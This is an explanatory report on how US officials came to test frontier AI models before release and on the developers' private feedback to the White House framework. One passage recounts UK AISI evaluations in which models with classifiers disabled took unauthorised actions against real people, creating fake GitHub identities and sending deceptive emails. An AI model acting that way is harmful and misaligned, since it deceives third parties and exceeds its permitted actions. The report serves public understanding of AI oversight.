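# How AI developers respond to government testing before release, and why they keep their feedback private

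## How governments came to test AI models before release

In pre-release testing, a government body evaluates an AI model before the developer makes it available to customers or the public. Testers concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and on abilities that affect national security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, has done most of this work. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). American developers take part voluntarily.

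In the summer of 2026, the White House wrote a framework for reviewing AI models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented privately on a draft, and the White House has published neither the framework nor the comments. None of the three companies is known to have fully explained why it keeps its comments private. Public information about the process comes from a presidential order, agency announcements and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some of these sources are much more reliable than others.

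### What a developer hands over

Commercial AI models have safeguards, which are the training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. Government testers want to know what a model could do without them, so developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. These versions can be more dangerous than the ones the companies sell. Evaluators from other agencies may join in and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments and cover further assessment after a model's release.

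This testing carries its own risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations that UK AISI ran in July 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous cyber activity. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The 19 actions included fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and deceptive emails. The institute attributed them all to a few connected behaviours and is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

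### From the first agreements to Mythos

The first formal American arrangements date from 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

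A 2023 executive order by President Biden led to the institute's creation. The Trump administration renamed it, and observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development. However, it continued testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

A single model, Anthropic's Mythos, changed the politics. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos and said it was too powerful for a public release. Over the next two months, by Anthropic's own count, Mythos found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in open source software (Insurance Journal, 2026). Such a list is as useful to attackers as to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic had long said that other laboratories would soon catch up, and ChatGPT was already among the strongest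 models in UK AISI's tests of reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography.

Within weeks, the White House was considering a formal role. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans at the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which also relayed a New York Times report on the options. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release. The order President Trump signed in June was close to that option.

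CAISI acted first, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. Five leading American developers now had testing arrangements with CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had designated as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

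In the same announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The number of pre-release tests could be well below 40, because NIST gave the figure directly after a sentence that covers assessments before and after release and "other research". Press accounts sometimes treat the whole figure as a count of pre-release tests. The announcement does not break it down by company.

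### Section 3 of the June order

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the only public document that sets out what the review should look like. Most of it concerns defending government computer systems, but Section 3 covers frontier models and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to act.

The order's opening lines put three departments in charge: the Treasury; the Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; and Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute. The order never mentions CAISI, which the Commerce Department had presented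 four weeks earlier as the industry's main point of contact with the government.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and officials from the Department of War. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a company training a model cannot look up whether the model is about to reach it.

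Clause (b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", so the order itself authorises the companies' part in the drafting. The clause lists three things a developer should be able to do under the framework, including approaching the government to find out whether a model under development counts as covered.

Another is to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order makes that access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model), safeguards for intellectual property, and requirements on use and nondisclosure. These conditions are probably meant to restrain the officials who receive the model, but the text leaves open whether a nondisclosure term might also bind the company. If it did, that could help explain why companies say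 so little.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive a covered model ahead of its wider release. News reports usually describe the 30 days as the month before public release, as Forlini (2026) did in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If trusted partners get the model some weeks before the public does, the government's access can begin well over a month before launch.

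The developer and the government choose those partners together, under the last part of clause (b). The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for the choice, but an earlier section suggests the kind of user intended. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access also has commercial value for both the partner and the developer.

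Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause governs how officials may read section 3 but does not change the government's other legal powers. That same month, the administration placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which, according to Forlini, "effectively" took them off the market.

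Reviews began before the framework was in place. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to officials ahead of release. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor therefore expected the document to mirror evaluations already under way.

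### The meeting of 4 August and the reported contents of the framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The next day companies attended staff-level meetings at the White House to go through it. No official attendance list is public. Forlini, citing people familiar with the matter, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with smaller companies. Nolan also named Google, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* independently reported that Nvidia staff attended. None of these accounts names xAI, which had signed with CAISI in May, but this is weak evidence that it stayed away because the accounts also mention unnamed companies. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Nolan reported that those who attended agreed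 to the arrangement.

The White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so participants have been working largely from memory. Everything below about its contents comes from reporters who heard it from people who had attended the briefings or heard about them. The White House has not confirmed the details.

The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. Its sources said the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Developers of closed-source models keep the trained parameters private. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are not covered, and the framework reportedly adds that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art"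 or "national security risk". In September a source told Axios that the government was in effect assuming companies would know when they were making a new frontier model.

The reported definition does not fit well with the June order. The order uses cyber capability, measured on a classified benchmark, as its test and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The reported definition covers a broader kind of danger but a narrower class of models. The drafters may have added their own conditions, or people who could not copy the text may have given reporters a loose paraphrase. Only the document would settle the question.

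Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This lets testers examine roughly what customers will get, but if they find something alarming, the developer has little time to retrain the model before launch. Nolan noted that practice in July had already looked roughly like this.

During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had access to them. Various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the review takes place under security terms the parties have agreed to.

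Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review period, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to suggest the developer's employees. That would be a serious constraint, since AI companies use their unreleased models internally. But the order's language on insider risk would fit a limit on government employees just as well.

The sources did not know which organisations would be trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify. A month later, the September report found that companies were still unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models. It also said the final text had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The document was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that month.

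### Who runs the process now

The June order sets out a division of labour, but in practice it was unsettled from the start. In mid-August the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do in evaluating models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two of the offices involved, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, have also changed leaders during 2026.

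On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) also reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department is one of the three that lead under section 3 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

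CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly this year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, who announced the May agreements, resigned in July, and the NIST director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, cited a White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

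*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation dated 8 November, found that the centre still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. It is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics told the news agency that findings might now be softened to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

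The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that had run the talks on the framework, then lost its director, Cairncross. Congress created ONCD in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy, though Lawfare doubted that it was really driving the administration's response to Mythos. Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). She held the role for only days because Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post, and a nominee cannot also hold the job in an acting capacity (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). The acting role went to Clayton, and Davies stays on as a senior adviser until the Senate votes.

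Clayton heads the intelligence community, the Super Intelligence Force and, for now, ONCD. A White House official quoted in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) said that Clayton had already worked closely with ONCD and the NSA in the AI role. It is unclear whether Clayton also took over Cairncross's share in managing CAISI. CISA also has an acting director, Nick Andersen. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described bipartisan opposition to the nominee for the permanent job, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir. At the end of November, ONCD, CISA and CAISI all had acting heads.

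## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told the White House in private

ONCD began talking with AI developers in the spring, months before its change of leadership. The companies gave officials feedback off the public record, first on the June order and then on the framework, and have not published it. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about the framework, even after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Most of the detail therefore comes from anonymous sources, and some of it only from articles that repeat another outlet's reporting.

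### Ninety days or fourteen

On 19 May 2026, ONCD briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information. Two people told The Information that cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks also sent representatives. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) brought the plan to the wider public the next day, using a written summary that a second source confirmed.

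Politico later obtained and published the seven-page draft order. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a model "up to 90 days before they plan to release such models" to trusted partners (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). As in the signed order, the limit was counted back from the release to partners. If a developer planned four weeks of partner access, officials could have had the model almost four months before the public did. With a 14-day limit, they would have had it six weeks before the public.

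*White House postpones executive order on AI*, a CNN report by Gold and Holmes, cites two people with knowledge of the discussions who said some of the AI companies involved preferred a shorter review, "such as 14 days". *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report in The Standard, credits The Information and other outlets with a similar account. None of these reports names the companies that wanted 14 days, so they don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was among them. According to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), The New York Times described the earlier draft differently, as letting companies share models 14 to 90 days before release. The Times may have seen another version or combined the government's figure with the industry's.

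WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that AI companies and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, warned that a 90-day window would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Even when a testing period is voluntary, its upper limit can also become an expectation. If officials have 90 days in mind, a company that offers two weeks may look uncooperative.

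A technology industry source raised two other concerns in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Companies did not know whether sharing a model with the US government for 90 days would stop them from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. This mattered to any developer that also worked with UK AISI. The source also asked what expertise the Treasury had in finding and fixing security flaws. The signed order kept the Treasury's leading role.

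OpenAI and Anthropic did not oppose the plan as a whole. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports, without giving a source, that both had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. An anonymous person told Semafor the same about OpenAI. Neither account gives Google's position.

### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters in the Oval Office, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," and added that the order could get in the way of the American lead over China. It is less certain who influenced the decision.

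The evidence is strongest for Sacks. The Standard, citing Politico, reported that Sacks called the president that Thursday morning, surprising White House staff. Gizmodo, also citing Politico, reported that he approached the president on Wednesday night, so they may have spoken more than once. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose the testing framework.

Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would act as a licensing regime in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. These objections come from anonymous accounts, but they fit what he said publicly. On a podcast that month, he described government approval before release as "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping their most dangerous models from the public.

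Accounts conflict on whether Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped stop the signing. Anonymous sources told Semafor that the two men and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it, and the Washington Post reported last-minute calls from all three. Musk replied on X that this was false, that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Both sides agree that the two men spoke to Trump, but disagree about when. Musk and Meta have an interest in denying the story, although they did so on the record. The press accounts support one another, but readers cannot tell whether the same few people spoke to several outlets.

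Other explanations circulated. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation". According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent more junior staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the order, but if the anonymous accounts are right, leaders of competing companies helped stop it. AI companies were therefore divided over the order in May.

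### How the limit became 30 days

The order that Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. WIRED gave the fullest account of the change, based on two officials and other people familiar with the talks. After the cancelled signing, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then revived the plan with help from Bessent and Cairncross. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough support from industry and approved the order that night.

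According to WIRED's sources, companies pressed for a shorter review, and some also urged the White House not to abandon it. The sources did not name the executives or say who first proposed 30 days.

The on-the-record statements are much vaguer. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the order reflected Trump's approach of "collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". Anthropic wrote on X that the order was "an important step" and that it looked forward to supporting its implementation. In these statements, neither Huston nor Anthropic mentioned the length of access or anything the companies had asked for.

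Apart from shortening the window, the administration made few substantive changes, according to WIRED. The published draft, written before Trump called off the signing, already ruled out mandatory licensing and made government access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. No public evidence shows whether officials or companies first wanted the nondisclosure requirement.

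### The joint edits of late July

After the order was signed, the talks turned to the framework. Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by 2 July the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. Two of the companies also faced government restrictions around that time. The Commerce Department had issued its export-control directive against Anthropic's models on 12 June, and the administration separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

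In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits, according to a Politico report repeated in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), a legal blog, wrote that ONCD had reportedly circulated the draft and that the companies "jointly submitted edits". It did not name its source and may have been repeating the Politico report. Axios also wrote that the three developers had given feedback on a draft before the deadline, without giving a source.

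The White House has not confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent edits or that they wrote them together. On 3 August an unnamed official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than those three, which implies that officials were talking to all three. The remark leaves open whether any of the other partners saw the draft.

If the edits were joint, they contain only what all three companies could agree on, and each company may also have made separate requests. A joint document would be harder to publish, because any company that released it would also reveal its competitors' positions.

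Little is known about what the companies told the White House. Axios reported that they wanted clarity early on about whether models under development would fall under the framework, but the finished text reportedly leaves its key terms vague. Perhaps the companies did not ask for sharper definitions in their edits, or officials refused. Officials may also have expected the classified cyber threshold to make clear which models are covered.

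### The request to keep running A/B tests

In one known request, the developers asked to remain free to run A/B tests, and the White House reportedly accepted. The exact wording of the request is unknown. The evidence is weak because accounts of the request repeat Politico's reporting, and neither the White House nor the companies have publicly confirmed it.

In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. An AI developer might compare how often users accept an answer, how often the model refuses harmless requests, or how much each reply costs to produce. These tests help a company choose which version to launch and can reveal faults that staff miss in the laboratory.

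A government review could interfere with tests on live users. The June order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, but it is unclear whether such a test is a release or part of the development before one. If it counted as a release, the developer would have to finish the government's review before trying the model on even a small share of users. On a service with 100 million users, a test on 1% would reach a million people.

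Choosing which version to submit can also be difficult. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit near-final models, but a developer in the middle of an A/B test has not yet decided which version will be final. It could submit every candidate, which would give the testers more work, or stop the A/B test early and submit one. The reported limits on employees' access to a model under review could also hinder A/B testing, if they apply to the developer's own staff.

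The same problem continues after launch, because companies keep adjusting their models, often by trying a revised version on some users first (A/B testing). If officials treated each revision as a new covered model with a full 30-day review, a company that revised its model every month would always have one under review. If the company were free to run A/B tests, it could keep improving the product during those reviews.

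That freedom could also weaken the review. Early access is meant to let officials find dangerous abilities before outsiders can use them. If a developer could test an unreviewed covered model on the public, some users would have those abilities before officials had finished their work, and a single skilled attacker could do serious harm. The risk would be much smaller if the exception covered only models that had already been reviewed, or minor changes such as the tone of replies. Without seeing the exception's wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House made a small practical concession or a large one.

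### What the companies had seen before 4 August

Two news reports seem to contradict each other. On 3 August, Axios wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given feedback on a draft. The next day, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework" before that day's meeting.

The reports most likely describe different versions. Five people told The Information that the White House had invited company staff to review the "completed version". The three developers could have commented on a draft in late July without seeing what officials did with it afterwards. This would also explain why Semafor's sources put Meta in the same position as the other three, although no report says that Meta saw the earlier draft.

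Some evidence suggests the sequence was less neat. Forlini described the text under discussion on 4 August as the "current draft" and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final. But a White House official had said the day before that the framework was complete, and that statement carries more weight on this point. Semafor's sources may also not have known about the July draft, if only a few people at each company had handled it.

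If the companies first saw the finished text on 4 August, they could not have checked before then whether officials had adopted their edits. Any earlier report that the White House had accepted the A/B testing request would have to be based on a promise or a revised draft. The companies also could not copy the document at the meeting to compare it with their edits later.

### Who declined to comment

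The clearest recorded refusals to comment come from the government. The White House declined to comment to CNN on 21 May about the postponed order. It declined again on 4 August, when Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios also asked whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond to several requests.

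Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios's questions on 21 May about their leaders' conversations with Trump. By the next day, Meta and Musk had both denied that those conversations had stopped the signing.

The reports that Axios, Semafor, Forlini and Gioino published on 3 and 4 August contain no on-the-record statement from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about their edits, and do not say that the companies declined to comment. Reporters may not have asked, or they may have asked and left out the refusal. Company staff may also have been among the anonymous people who described the talks. In June, Anthropic publicly welcomed the order within hours of its signing, but the August reports contain no similar statement from Anthropic about the framework.

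## When developers publish their views on testing and when they do not

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all written publicly about government testing. OpenAI published a detailed plan for it on 2 June 2026, the day of the June order. Less than two months later, the three companies reportedly sent the White House their private edits. The subject alone cannot explain why the edits stayed private, so how officials asked for the companies' views may matter more.

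### Four ways of responding

When a government holds a public consultation, it asks for comments and intends to publish them, so a company that responds knows competitors and journalists will read what it writes. A company can also publish a policy paper, often without being asked for its opinion, and it chooses the subject and date itself.

Developers give private feedback to officials who have shown them a draft or a plan, and neither side has promised to publish the feedback. When a company declines to comment to a reporter, it expresses no view on testing. The refusal is also weak evidence of secrecy, because the press office may have nothing to add.

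Google commented publicly on the US AI Action Plan in 2025, published its own paper on AI governance, reportedly edited the draft framework, and declined to elaborate on its May 2026 agreement with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also filed public comments, published policy papers and given private feedback, and both have probably declined to answer reporters' questions about testing.

### The 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan

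In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the administration's AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March.

OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March, two days before the deadline. Both companies put their submissions online, and Anthropic also published an announcement summarising its recommendations.

OpenAI marked its letter as approved for public dissemination and free of proprietary or confidential information, and said the government could reuse the contents without attribution. This wording was probably a standard declaration for the consultation. A company replying on those terms has to remove anything confidential first, so its public submission shows only what it is willing to let competitors read.

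The submissions still took positions on testing. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and give it legal authority to test models for national security risks, according to Just Security's comparison of the submissions. Google supported working with the intelligence agencies to evaluate threats, but opposed compulsory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets or details of a model's architecture. It warned that these "could provide a roadmap" for people trying to get around safeguards.

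OpenAI proposed a partnership with the Commerce Department that would give companies a single "front door" to the government. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* reported that participation would be "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies could receive protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

Developers also published a collective response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, sent its comments on 14 March and put them on its website as *FMF Response* (2025). The publication of this joint response weakens the idea that the 2026 edits stayed private simply because three competitors had written them together, although a trade body's general response reveals less about each member than line-by-line edits would.

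### What each company has asked for in public

By June 2026 OpenAI had moved well beyond voluntary participation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed that the most capable models be required to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

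In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argued that the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up, because an understaffed centre would miss its deadlines and models would be released without evaluation. Khan also noted that OpenAI would let companies redact their own transparency reports to protect security and trade secrets, with no one to settle disputes over the redactions.

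The paper departed from White House policy. OpenAI wanted a civilian body to lead the evaluations, while the June order gave the NSA a central role. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) highlighted this difference the next day. OpenAI was willing to publish its disagreement but kept it polite, calling the order "an important step forward".

The paper partly overlaps with what the developers reportedly asked for in private. In it, OpenAI wanted clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, so that companies could keep releasing improvements. The private request to keep running A/B tests would have served much the same purpose. OpenAI also wanted companies to stay free to share models with outside testers before or during the government's review. So in at least one area, the general concern was already public,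 and only the specific request and its wording were private.

Anthropic published its proposal eight days after OpenAI. Khan compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's system for aircraft, because under it the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The other large developers have taken quite different positions, which *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared in November.

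| Developer | What it has proposed | Could the government stop a release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Pielemeier and colleagues |
| OpenAI | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models | No, CAISI could only recommend changes | OpenAI |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Google favours certification over a discretionary power to block | Pielemeier and colleagues |
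| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses models for deployment | Yes, by withholding a licence | Pielemeier and colleagues |
| Meta | Developers give officials partly trained models and technical staff during training | Meta rejects the premise of review before release | Pielemeier and colleagues |

Microsoft's proposal dates from 2023, so the company may have changed its mind. Pielemeier and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. OpenAI's June paper rules out that power, but they relied on two other OpenAI documents. They compared only the five most vocal developers, which did not include xAI.

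Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". That position is especially hard to reconcile with the framework, because the June order allows government access for up to 30 days. Meta still reportedly sent staff to the White House meeting on 4 August.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree publicly about whether officials should be able to block a model, so they could hardly have taken a side in a joint set of edits.

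OpenAI kept publishing its views while the framework was being negotiated. On 15 July its chief global affairs officer set out the company's approach to state and federal law in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026).

### The CAISI agreements and the Joint Commitment

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI handled the news of their May agreements with CAISI differently. Microsoft published *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a blog post about its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. The company said it would work with NIST on adversarial assessments, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. The work would include shared datasets and procedures. Microsoft would also work with UK AISI to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

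Microsoft said it wanted government help because national security testing needs expertise that the agencies have and companies lack. It also promised to share what it learned. But it did not name the models it would submit, say how early it would give them to officials, or publish the agreements.

Google, xAI and Microsoft signed the same kind of agreement with the same agency, but only Microsoft is known to have explained its own at any length. Google declined to comment further on its agreement and xAI did not respond, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). This is thin evidence from a small business news site.

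Developers acted most publicly on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend), bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress reports.

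Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Neither Basu nor Duball lists government testing before release among the four layers. Microsoft did not sign the pledge.

Company leaders spoke freely about the resulting pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. But the signed pledge shows what the companies finally accepted, and little about what they asked for or opposed during the talks. For the framework, the public has no official account of either the outcome or the companies' negotiating positions.

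### The European code of practice

In the European Union, by comparison, developers had to take a public position on a finished text. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most advanced models.

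OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Google also published its objections, warning that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised other parts of the code. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

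These companies were willing to criticise a government in public, even one that would soon regulate them. But silence was harder because the Commission had published successive drafts, the final code and a list of signatories. A company missing from that list would have faced questions anyway. Even this relatively open process was less public in part, since the drafters also held separate workshops for model developers.

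The code's safety chapter mainly governs how developers assess and manage risks themselves, with some outside evaluation. It does not set up government testing like CAISI's, so the comparison is better evidence of how companies respond to an open process than of what they will reveal about government tests.

### Does the form of the consultation predict what companies publish?

One explanation for the pattern is that developers respond in the way officials ask them to. They publish their comments when officials ask for comments that can be made public, and reply privately when officials circulate a private draft. Private feedback is unpublished by definition, so this explanation is circular unless requests are classed as public or private by how officials made them.

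The main American cases fit this explanation. In 2025 OSTP asked for comments it could publish, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted them. In 2026 ONCD reportedly sent a draft to the same three companies, and none is known to have published its response. Both consultations touched on government testing. OpenAI is the closest comparison because it published its own plan in June and an essay in July, but not its edits to the framework.

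The May agreements fit this pattern less well, since the three companies dealt with the same agency and reacted differently. Company habits and commercial interests evidently matter too. Developers also comment publicly without being asked. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly complained about the government's involvement in their releases before the framework was finished, according to 杨's Chinese-language news report, *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*.

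A more serious difficulty is that the form of a consultation tends to change with its contents. The Action Plan invited broad recommendations about energy, exports, copyright and many other subjects. The framework covered a classified benchmark and procedures for handling unreleased models. Companies might have kept comments on such details private even if the White House had opened a public consultation. Circumstances had also changed, since the administration had restricted releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

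There are too few cases to separate these influences, and the three companies' responses are not independent, because the companies took part in the same two consultations and reportedly coordinated their edits. A public consultation on detailed testing procedures, or a private one on a harmless subject, would be a better test. The existing cases cannot show why any one company kept its edits private, but they do show that developers will discuss testing, and even criticise official policy, when they control the text or know in advance that it will be public.

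### Why the White House did not have to consult the public

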